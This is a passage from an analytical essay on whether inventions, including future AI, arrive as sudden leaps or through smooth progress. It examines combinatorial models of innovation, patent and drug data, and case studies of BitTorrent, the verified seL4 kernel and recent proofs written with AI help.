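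Ruthenis answered that he had been discussing how designs change, and that the effect on performance was a separate question. That distinction is fair, but it means he has argued against continuity in design and has not yet argued for a jump in results. He also preferred to reason about how AI works rather than compare it with other technologies.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes does expect a jump in results, with a new learning method, unlike language models, going from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding people after very little further research. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had described the general idea earlier. He thinks the main question is whether progress in early general AI will come from existing systems continuing to improve or from new systems that start out improving much faster. A search engine, for example, improves very quickly between not working and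 working a little.

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. Even if that is wrong, the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that can do what the cortex does.

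Byrnes guesses that an AI using the same method could learn to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computing power that trained GPT-4. Once the method did anything impressive, he thinks researchers would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, over zero to two years, to take it far beyond human ability. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems increasingly do the research themselves, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff even if AI does none of the research.

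His main reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficulties would therefore come before it became useful, and an AI that could reach human understanding on its own could probably go beyond it. Developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster and make many copies.

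Byrnes challenges people who expect smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from surpassing people, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

A commenter suggested that the first brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and that researchers would need time to make it efficient. Meanwhile, companies could run it in their largest data centres and combine it with language models. It would then be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card. The commenter added that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that getting from that core to today's performance still took many years of research. This is close to Hanson's 1998 argument. Byrnes replied in a later essay that language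 models improve slowly largely because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share.

Another commenter raised an objection similar to Ruthenis's account of evolution, arguing that evolution reached the human brain by small steps, so each innovation in it must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 such innovations, researchers might find a few, build a weak general AI and then take a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like AI wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do the same things better. By that reasoning, every improvement in language models shortens the remaining path from "impressive" to superhuman. It also makes the eventual jump smaller, because the new AI would be overtaking something stronger.

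Researchers also don't have to find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of simpler working engines, but a third commenter pointed out that someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. A design that developed gradually could therefore start working suddenly when someone rebuilds it.

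All this assumes that the cortex uses a method AI researchers don't already have. One reader of the essay doubted this and cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that several newer network designs match the transformer but don't do much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. If that is right, researchers may have already found much of the simple core, and existing AI would differ from the brain mostly in size, data and detail.

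## The view that combining known parts can itself be a leap

An advance can be sudden even if it consists entirely of known parts, because some parts are of little use without the others. People who hold this third view agree with Hanson that inventors mostly join existing components, and with Yudkowsky that the result can go far beyond what a trend would suggest.

The iPod is a simple example. Companies were selling portable music players before 2001, but none had storage that was small and cheap and could hold a large number of songs. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, recounts that Steve Jobs wanted a much better player and was willing to wait for the missing part. In February 2001 he learned that Toshiba was starting to make a miniature hard drive, and Apple released the iPod the same year. Toshiba's drive was a smaller version of a familiar product, but it was the last part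 Apple needed.

### Twenty parts

Suppose there are 20 possible parts, and each set of five makes a different product. Someone who has *n* of the parts can make *n*!/(5!(*n* − 5)!) products.

| Parts held | Products possible | Share of all products |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 252 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 3,003 | 19% |
| 19 | 11,628 | 75% |
| 20 | 15,504 | 100% |

Suppose there are 20 parts to discover, and every set of five makes a different product. The first ten parts allow only 252 of the 15,504 possible products. The last part adds 3,876, a quarter of the total and about fifteen times as many as the first ten allow. Any other part would have added just as many if it had come last, because each belongs to 3,876 products. Crediting the whole gain to the latest discovery therefore partly mistakes its timing for its importance.

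However, the total grows gradually rather than in a jump. The eighteenth part adds 2,380 products, the nineteenth 3,060 and the twentieth 3,876, so the curve steepens steadily. Percentage growth even slows, since the tenth part doubles the number of products and the twentieth raises it by only a third.

A single product that needs five particular parts, however, goes from impossible to possible when the fifth arrives. If all products are worth about the same, these small jumps blend into the smooth curve, but if one is worth more than all the others together, total value jumps when its last part arrives. So the third view requires a few combinations to be worth far more than the rest, in addition to a large number of combinations.

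In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) did this kind of counting with real products. One of their collections held 56,498 recipes that used 381 ingredients. When they kept only the first third of the ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, they could make 597 of the recipes, about 1%. A cook with a third of the ingredients has roughly a one-in-three chance of having any given ingredient and a one-in-nine chance of having any given two, so the more ingredients a recipe needs, the less likely the cook is to be able to make it.

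The same arithmetic changes which ingredients are most useful. Fink and colleagues define a component's usefulness as the number of makeable products that contain it. For products with *s* components, usefulness grows roughly as *n* to the power *s* − 1. Tripling the size of the kitchen therefore triples the number of two-ingredient recipes that use a given ingredient, but multiplies the number of five-ingredient ones by about 81. In the small kitchen, cocoa appeared in 89 recipes and cayenne in 43. In the full kitchen, cayenne overtook cocoa, 7,950 recipes to 4,801, because its recipes average about 11 ingredients and cocoa's about seven.

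The researchers could predict this reversal from the small kitchen alone, although their estimates of the two final numbers were less than half the true values. Reversals were much more common in software, where the researchers studied 1,158 products built with 993 development tools. Always choosing the tool that immediately allowed the most new products gave about ten times as many products early on, but choosing tools for their later usefulness did much better in the end. A component can therefore seem to be of little use for years and then turn out to be essential. But the researchers counted each product equally and worked from a complete list of products that people had already invented, which an inventor doesn't have.

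### Why more combinations need not mean faster progress

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) offered an explanation for why economies grow at a fairly steady rate even though combinations multiply so quickly. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties plant breeders get by crossing existing ones, and argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn a huge supply of possible ideas into usable ones.

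The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs (*n* ideas form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). If 1% of the pairs are good, testing them all produces 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these produce about 60 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for five rounds and then accelerates sharply.

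Suppose testing a pair costs $1 million. The entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That would cover the 1.6 million new pairs in round five but not the 153 million in round six, so from then on money would limit how fast pairs could be tested.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in a form that makes the reason clear. Let *H* be the number of untested combinations and *R* the total spending on research, so that each combination gets *R*/*H*. The chance of success, π, rises with the money spent on each one. The number of successful new ideas is then

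*H* × π(*R*/*H*).

When the number of combinations, *H*, is enormous, each combination gets very little of the research budget, *R*, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to the money it gets, or *cR*/*H* for some constant *c*. Multiplying by *H* gives the expected number of new ideas, *cR*, which doesn't depend on *H*. More combinations would therefore add no new ideas, while doubling the research budget would double the number. If research gets a fixed share of output and output grows in step with knowledge, growth settles at a constant percentage rate.

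In this model, everything comes from recombination and progress is still smooth, but it could speed up suddenly if the cost of testing fell sharply. That is one reason to be interested in mathematics, where AI systems can propose combinations of known results and a computer can check the proofs. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose 2018 model the same essay describes, doubt that AI can remove the limit for good. Just 266 ideas can be combined into about 10⁸⁰ different sets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

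Weitzman's model divides ideas into useful and useless ones, while *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) lets their quality vary. If the productivity of combinations follows a normal distribution and the best method so far is one standard deviation above average, about one new combination in six will beat it. At five standard deviations, only about one in 3.5 million will. The best of *N* random draws tends to lie around √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average. So although *n* components form 2ⁿ possible sets, the best combination improves only in proportion to √*n*.

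Jones also assumes that researchers use no resources to sort through the possibilities, only to develop the promising ones. His result depends on extremely good combinations being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Under a distribution with fatter tails, one combination can beat all earlier ones by a wide margin. The dispute between Hanson's claim that no innovation dominates and the third view is partly about which kind of distribution describes technology, and counting combinations cannot settle that.

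### Circuits made from circuits

These models don't describe how anyone gets from simple components to a complicated invention. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak built a small artificial world to study this. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that it would be hard to determine by computer whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, which makes ammonia, did anything useful. Logic circuits avoid the problem because a computer can work out exactly what each one does.

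In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) usually started their program with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step the program chose up to 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and compared the result with a list of goals, such as adding two binary numbers. It kept a new circuit if it came closer to a goal than any existing one, or did the same job more efficiently. Every circuit it kept became a component for later ones.

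In one set of runs, the program took at most 64,000 steps to build a circuit that correctly adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as that circuit, so a random search would have had practically no chance of finding it. The program also found new circuits in bursts. Soon after it found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs.

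The program depended heavily on its intermediate goals. The runs that produced the eight-digit adder used a short list of goals chosen to lead towards it. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a four-digit adder. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder (which adds two binary digits and a carried digit) from the short list, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

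The experiment therefore supports two of the rival views. A key component can quickly make many others possible, as the third view suggests. But the program never made a large leap without useful intermediate steps. Even the two-digit adder developed from a circuit that got the higher digits right and the lowest one wrong, which the program had kept because it was partly correct. That resembles Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

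Human inventors are less restricted than this program. An engineer who understands addition can design an adder without waiting for random wiring to produce one. But Arthur and Polak chose goals with a regular structure, in which large circuits repeat the patterns of small ones, and the program often failed when they used random functions instead. Real problems may also lack such intermediate stages.

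The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. The essay *Adjacent Possible* borrows an image from the writer Steven Johnson, in which each invention opens a door to a room with more doors, to explain why people so often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Its examples are the telephone in 1876 and, more recently, the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown. Once the last component is available, anyone who knows the field can find the combination. These simultaneous discoveries are some of the better evidence for the third view, since they suggest that the components mattered more than any particular inventor.

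Gutenberg's printing press, the essay's main example, does not fit its image neatly. The press combined movable type, ink, paper and the wine press, but Gutenberg also had to develop an oil-based ink, adapt the press and invent moulds for the type. The essay also describes the Manhattan and Apollo projects as many steps away from anything that existed when they began, and their teams succeeded by making the missing parts themselves.

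### Counting combinations in patents and drugs

Patent records offer a way to measure how much invention is recombination. The US Patent Office assigns each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. The codes, of which there are about 161,000, are quite specific. One covers the use of superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring or testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed these codes for patents granted between 1790 and 2010.

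In the study, 77% of the patents combined at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share fell to about 12% by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an existing one. These proportions stayed stable for almost two centuries. If inventors had picked combinations at random, they would almost never have repeated one, so they were clearly returning to combinations that worked.

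New codes became rare after about 1870. About 150,000 had appeared by the late nineteenth century, and only about 11,000 have appeared since. The United States has granted millions of patents in that later period, so well under 1% of them could have introduced a new code.

The Patent Office's methods make this evidence for recombination look stronger than it is. When examiners create a code, they add it to every earlier patent that used the technology, so a technology first recognised as important in 1950 can appear in the data as a component from 1880. The resulting record is consistent, but it doesn't show what inventors at the time thought they had available.

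The codes also don't measure the size of an advance. Youn and colleagues mention the patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. The technique helped create the biotechnology industry, but 20 of the patent's 24 codes belong to the same broad class, so by this measure the invention was mostly a combination of closely related things.

Chemistry provides a stricter definition of a component. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Standard software identifies the groups, so nobody has to decide after the fact what counts as a component. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. More than half of the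 recombinations used at least one group that was new to the drug's maker and had been introduced by another firm.

Recombination produced most of the drugs, but among those that reached clinical trials, drugs with a new group were worth more on average. The company's share price rose further when it patented them, and later patents cited them more often. This counts against the idea that combining known parts is usually the way to a large advance, although averages don't show where the very largest advances came from. In Teng's economic model, removing recombination would cut growth in the field by 80% at first and eventually stop it, because new groups become harder to find.

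### Is everything a recombination?

Almost anything looks like a recombination in hindsight if you break it into small enough parts. Every circuit in Arthur and Polak's experiment is a combination of NAND gates. Every English novel is a combination of 26 letters, but knowing the alphabet doesn't make writing a novel routine. Arguments about software have the same problem. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a known way of searching through moves with neural networks, and people can call this familiar or new depending on how finely they divide it.

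If every possible invention is a recombination, then calling a particular one a recombination tells us nothing about it. The claim is informative only if the parts are specific enough that some inventions would need a part that didn't exist. Arthur and Polak allow for such cases in a note, where they say that all technologies ultimately depend on natural phenomena that people have learned to use. The atomic bomb depended on a newly discovered phenomenon, nuclear fission.

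A second difficulty is that a team can have all the parts without knowing which to combine. Suppose that only one of the 15,504 sets in the 20-part example makes anything useful. A team that tried one set a day would need up to 42 years to find it, while someone with the same parts who knew the right five could build the product the next day. One could reasonably say that this knowledge is the new idea, and that the product was not really available from known components.

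The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work this way. He wrote that to invent is to choose, but that an inventor can't examine every combination as a customer looks through samples, because a lifetime would be too short. The useless combinations never come to the inventor's mind. Teppo Felin and Madison Singel, whom Diamond cites, argue that theories direct people towards promising combinations. Diamond thinks practical experience often matters more. His example is the railway engineer George Stephenson, who had no schooling as a child but had spent years taking steam engines apart.

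This objection is strongest when the useful combination is hard to find and easy to use. A single person can then make the leap with very little warning. The objection is weaker when many people have already thought of the combination and only one part is missing, as with the iPod. Anyone who follows the development of that part can see the leap coming.

Diamond's main target is an equation that Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and colleagues published in 2023 to explain the growth of technology. If *M* is the number of different goods, they add in each period

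*P* × (α₁*M* + α₂ × [number of pairs] + α₃ × [number of triples] + …),

where the α terms give the share of combinations that are plausible and *P* is the chance that a plausible one becomes a valuable good. The equation produces a very long period of slow growth and then an explosion, which they compare with the Industrial Revolution.

Diamond objects that *P* and the α terms are fixed numbers, so nothing inventors, entrepreneurs or governments do can affect the result. The model sets *P* at 0.0006 and excludes combinations of more than four goods, although even a pencil needs wood, paint, graphite, a metal band and a rubber. He argues that the numbers were picked to fit the historical curve and that the good fit was then treated as evidence. He also points to North and South Korea, which began with the same technology in 1945 but diverged widely.

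The equation also counts a slightly better mop and a rocket to Mars as one new good each. This is the most damaging of his criticisms to the third view, because a model that counts all goods equally cannot be used to tell whether any of them was a leap.

Diamond is less convincing when he treats deliberate effort as an alternative to combination. When Jobs wanted strong, light glass for the iPhone, he found that the glassmaker Corning had already invented a suitable kind but wasn't producing it because it had seen no market for it. Jobs persuaded the company, and it was making the glass within six months. His determination clearly mattered, but he used it to get a known component that the phone still lacked. Diamond's cases mostly show that somebody has to want the combination, choose it and sometimes pay for the last part, but they don't show that the parts have to be new.

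### How to test the claim

The claim that an invention combines existing components can be tested only if researchers list the components without looking at the invention. Functional groups provide such a list for drugs. For software, researchers could list the methods that had published, working versions by a certain date and describe each in as much detail as its inventors did. An invention that needed anything else would count against the claim. Knowledge of how to join the methods should count as a component only if somebody had written it down by that date.

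A stronger test would be to give the list of components to skilled teams that don't know the answer. If several of them reached the result with a reasonable amount of work, the components were sufficient. If they all failed until someone told them which parts to join, choosing those parts was the discovery. Independent inventions are a rough natural version of this experiment, though people are more likely to notice when two teams succeeded than when a second team tried and failed.

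Researchers can also measure how much of a gain comes from the combination itself. Suppose a program scores 20 points on some test. Adding method A raises the score to 25, adding method B raises it to 30, and adding both raises it to 80. Separately the methods contribute 5 and 10 points, so together they should reach 35. The other 45 points come from their working together:

80 − 25 − 30 + 20 = 45.

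An ablation, which removes one component from the finished program, would not by itself show how much of the gain comes from components working together. If removing A lowers the score by 50 points and removing B lowers it by 55, the losses add up to 105, even though the total gain was only 60. Researchers need to test all four versions (neither component, A alone, B alone, and both), and with five components they would need 32. They can then compare the full gain with the earlier trend, since parts can work together very well and still produce only an ordinary year's progress.

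Any estimate of how likely the next combination of known parts is to be a leap must also count the combinations that failed. Patent files and lists of software products contain the ones that worked well enough for someone to register or release them. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament that worked in his light bulb, but a record of the finished bulb would include only one of them.

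## BitTorrent and the seL4 kernel taken apart

BitTorrent is a system for distributing large files, and seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code is correct. Both drew heavily on ideas that were already public, but one programmer released the first version of BitTorrent after a few months, while seL4 took a team more than 20 person-years. The two can be compared by which parts already existed, what the makers added, how much work it took to join everything, and how far the result went beyond what came before.

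### How BitTorrent works

An ordinary website sends a complete copy of a file to everyone who downloads it, so the publisher pays for all the uploading. With BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, people downloading the same file also send parts of it to each other. Cohen described the design in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003).

The publisher's program cuts the file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each. For each piece it calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the piece. The publisher puts these hashes in a small file on a website. Downloaders can then safely accept pieces from strangers, because their programs throw away any piece that doesn't match its hash.

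The small file also contains the address of a tracker, a server that keeps a list of the people downloading the file (the peers). The tracker gives each newcomer a random selection of peers, and the peers arrange everything else among themselves. The tracker doesn't hold the file being shared, and Cohen put its traffic at about a thousandth of the total.

Each program tells its peers which pieces it has, and usually requests the piece that the fewest of them have. This rarest-first rule copies scarce pieces before the peers that have them leave, and it keeps peers from repeatedly requesting the same piece from the original source. A new peer has nothing to trade, so it starts with a random piece, which it can usually get faster than a rare one.

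Programs use a form of tit-for-tat to decide which peers to send pieces to. Each program normally uploads to the four peers that have recently sent it data the fastest, and it reconsiders the choice every ten seconds. To find better partners, it also uploads to one peer regardless of what that peer sends back, switching to a new one every 30 seconds. This also lets newcomers get their first pieces.

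### Where BitTorrent's parts came from

Most of these parts had close forerunners.

| Part of BitTorrent | Forerunner |
|---|---|
| A central server puts users in touch, and they send files directly to each other | Napster, 1999 |
| A separate hash for each part of a file, with parts coming from several people at once | eDonkey2000, 2000 |
| Downloaders pass on what they have before they have the whole file | eDonkey2000, 2000, and Swarmcast, 2001 |
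| A reward for uploading | Mojo Nation, 2000, which paid users in a digital currency |
| Returning other people's recent behaviour | Tit-for-tat, from game theory, about 1980 |

Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the same players met repeatedly, tit-for-tat was the most successful program. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Cohen compares BitTorrent's trial uploads to that first cooperative move. BitTorrent's rarest-first rule has no obvious forerunner among the programs in the table.

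Cohen had worked on Mojo Nation, and much of his contribution to BitTorrent was deciding what to leave out. BitTorrent has no currency, because a peer that uploads is rewarded immediately with faster downloads. It has no search function, though search had been central to Napster. It also omits erasure codes, which Swarmcast used to let a downloader rebuild a file from any large enough set of packets. Cohen wrote that it was enough for peers to announce which pieces they had.

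He still had to get the details right. An early version chose partners by how much data they had sent over a long period, but it performed poorly because the value of a connection changes quickly. He also made the program very easy to use, which he thought might have mattered even more than its performance. People clicked a link and chose where to save the file.

Cohen started work on BitTorrent in the spring of 2001 and released a first version that July. That is very little work for such a widely used system, although he had already learned a lot at Mojo Nation. eDonkey2000, Swarmcast and BitTorrent appeared close together, which suggests that the components were ready and that several people could see roughly how to combine them. But programs made from nearly the same components fared quite differently, so Cohen's choice of components and rules probably mattered too.

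It is less clear that tit-for-tat deserves the credit it usually gets. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* found that all peers contribute resources that do not directly improve their own download speed, and that a selfish program can exploit this. *BitTorrent is an Auction* reports that even if every peer hides some of its pieces from the others, downloads slow down surprisingly little. The same study concludes that rarest-first selection naturally discourages peers from trying to corner the supply of a piece. Some uploading also happens by default. In 2003, the standard program kept sending pieces until the user closed its window, often long after the download had finished.

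### What sharing gained

The total amount that people download has to equal the total amount that someone uploads. Suppose a server that can send *S* megabits per second has a file of *F* megabits for *N* people. On its own it needs *NF*/*S* seconds. If each recipient can also upload at *u* and download at *d* megabits per second, the time is at least the largest of

*F*/*S*,  *F*/*d*  and  *NF*/(*S* + *Nu*).

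The server has to send at least one full copy, each person has to receive one, and everyone's combined upload capacity has to cover all the copies.

A 1 GB file is 8,000 megabits. Sending it to 1,000 people from a 100 Mbit/s server takes 8,000,000/100 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If each recipient also uploads at 10 Mbit/s, the lower bound is 8,000,000/(100 + 10,000) = 792 seconds, or about 13 minutes, provided they can all download slightly faster than 10 Mbit/s.

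| Recipients | Server alone | Lower bound with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 2.2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | 9.3 days | 13 minutes |

When recipients share the file with each other, distribution time hardly grows with the size of the audience, because each new recipient adds about as much capacity as they use.

Few homes could upload at 10 Mbit/s in 2001. At 128 kbit/s, a common limit on home broadband at the time, sharing would only reduce the 22 hours to a little under 10. But a publisher who also had a home connection would need about two years to send 1,000 copies without sharing, and as little as 17 hours with it. So BitTorrent was a modest improvement for a company with a fast server, but it let ordinary people do something that had been practically impossible.

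This compares BitTorrent with an ordinary server. eDonkey2000 and Swarmcast also let downloaders pass on unfinished files, so the same lower bound applied to them, and BitTorrent could improve on them only by getting closer to that bound. Cohen did not publish a speed comparison, but he reported that BitTorrent routinely served files of hundreds of megabytes to hundreds of people at once, and sometimes to more than a thousand.

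CacheLogic, a British company that monitored networks, estimated in 2004 that BitTorrent accounted for about 35% of all internet traffic. In 2008 and 2009 the German company ipoque found that all file-sharing programs made up roughly 43% to 70% of traffic, depending on the region. These figures show that BitTorrent became popular, but they can't be used to measure a discontinuity, because people already exchanged huge amounts of data through programs such as Kazaa, and BitTorrent took over some of that traffic. Without a record of how fast earlier programs distributed files, there is no trend to compare BitTorrent with.

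### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by running as much as possible outside it, so that device drivers, for example, run as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the code always does what its specification describes.

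The proof is machine-checked, which means that people work out the argument and write it in a formal language, and a program called Isabelle checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification gives the effect of each operation without explaining how the kernel achieves it. For instance, it allows the scheduler, which decides what runs next, to pick any program that is ready. The executable specification adds a method, which for the scheduler is to take programs in order of priority. The C code implements that method with pointers and queues in memory.

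The proof shows that each level refines the one above, meaning that it never does anything the higher level forbids. Let *R* be a relation that matches states of the detailed system to states of the abstract one, and suppose it holds between *s* and σ. Whenever the detailed system can move from *s* to *s*′, the abstract system must be able to move from σ to some σ′ for which *R* holds between *s*′ and σ′. If the two systems also start in matching states, every state the detailed system reaches matches one the abstract system can reach. The team proved this for both pairs of adjacent levels, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

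| Level | Size | Proof linking it to the level above | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | – | 4 person-months to write |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |

The 2009 proof implies that the kernel can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, as long as the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It doesn't guarantee that the specification is what users want. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144.

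### What existed and what the team had to build

seL4's general design came from the L4 family of microkernels, which Jochen Liedtke had started in the 1990s. The team took the idea of capabilities partly from an earlier system called EROS. A capability is a token that refers to an object and gives its holder certain rights over it. The Isabelle proof assistant dated from the 1980s, and refinement was older.

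Other people had tried to combine these things. In the late 1970s a group at UCLA tried to prove a kernel correct by refinement. In five person-years it finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. A later project completed a proof for KIT, an idealised kernel of 320 lines of artificial assembly code. Verisoft, which ran at the same time as the seL4 project, aimed to verify everything from the hardware to the applications, and accepted a kernel that ran about a hundred times slower.

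The seL4 team had to build much of what connected the known parts. It wrote an exact mathematical description of a large subset of C, down to the layout of bytes in memory. It also built a framework for carrying proofs from one level to the next, along with libraries and automation for Isabelle. One of its tools generates both C code for packing data into a few bits and a proof that the code is correct.

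The proof took about 20 person-years, about 9 for reusable tools and 11 for seL4 itself. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would now take 6 person-years. On that estimate, about 70% of the effort went into things the team had to build or learn the first time. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years.

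The team also changed the kernel to make the proof possible. It runs on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off, and checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. The programmers gave up some features of C, such as calling functions through pointers. These changes did not make the kernel slow. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles using fast C code that was not yet part of the verified kernel, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in another L4 kernel on the same chip.

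The seL4 team verified a much larger and faster kernel than its predecessors had. Its C code was about 27 times as long as KIT, which had appeared two decades earlier. But two kernels are too few to establish a trend, and AI Impacts' method leaves out "firsts" like this proof.

### Why the proof took so long

The parts of a kernel affect one another, and a proof has to account for that. Much of the seL4 proof concerns invariants, facts that have to be true before and after every operation. One invariant is that links in certain lists point back correctly. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which meant showing that no kernel operation breaks any of them. About 80% of the effort in the first refinement step went into invariants.

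Adding a feature could therefore break proofs about unchanged code. When the team added a system call that bundled some existing ones, the programming took a day and the proof less than a week. Adding a single-use type of capability for sending replies changed less than 5% of the code, but it violated several properties of capabilities that the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

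Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's authors, discusses the general pattern in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. A study of interactive proofs found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement that people are proving. If a specification has size *S*, the cost is then roughly proportional to *S*². Splitting the system into *k* independent modules would reduce it to

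*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*,

so ten modules would cut the cost to a tenth, ignoring the work of showing that they fit together. Heiser says this wouldn't help with seL4, because a microkernel is what remains after its designers have removed everything that separates easily.

BitTorrent was easier to put together than seL4 because its parts were much more independent. Cohen could replace the rule for choosing partners without changing the hashes or the tracker, and a slightly wrong rule slowed downloads but didn't make them fail. A single missing step in seL4's proof would have left the kernel unverified. This difference, more than the novelty of the parts, explains much of why BitTorrent took a few months and seL4 took 20 person-years.

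Other people then used seL4 as a component. The team and its colleagues extended the proofs to the compiled machine code and to rules about which programs can read or change each other's data, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing used seL4 in an autonomous helicopter. In 2013, hired attackers took over the original version so completely that they could have crashed the helicopter. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the system, using seL4 to keep its parts separate. On a flight in February 2017, attacks compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safety of the flight, even though most of the helicopter's software had not been formally verified.

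### Proofs written by AI

By 2026 AI had made such proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that proofs are well suited to language models because they are hard for people to find but easy for a machine to check. A model can propose any number of proofs, and the checker will reject the wrong ones. Donaldson had switched from proofs to random testing in the 2010s because he couldn't make proofs work on large programs. He thinks the best models of late 2025 were a step change, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a prover he had never used.

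Several other people report saving a lot of time. Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the Move programming language in 39,000 lines of Lean. According to Lean (2026), this took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five or six months without it. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher describes producing a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same person several months by hand. These comparisons rely mostly on people's own estimates of how long they would otherwise have needed, but the savings are too large to be explained by errors in those estimates.

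A general-purpose AI can write the proofs. Earlier systems learned from human proofs to predict the next step and searched through the possible continuations. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and got better results than with tools built specifically for proofs.

The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else during that time, they spent about 0.6 person-years, around a twentieth of the 11 person-years spent on the proof specific to seL4. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the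 researchers also rented several cloud machines.

The xv6 proof allows for several processors running at once, disks that write directly to memory, and sudden power failures, none of which the original seL4 proof covered. It also starts from the compiled machine code, so it doesn't need to assume that the compiler is correct. The xv6 researchers proved, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in response. But they didn't prove that xv6 always responds, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. The seL4 team proved that kernel calls always finish, and later proved results about secrecy.

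Kaashoek and Zeldovich also started with better components. The international body behind the RISC-V processor design had already published a detailed formal model of it. Iris, another existing system, let them reason about one processor at a time while allowing for what the others might do. Other people had spent years building these components, just as seL4's tools had taken 9 person-years. The AI agents mainly reduced the work of combining the components.

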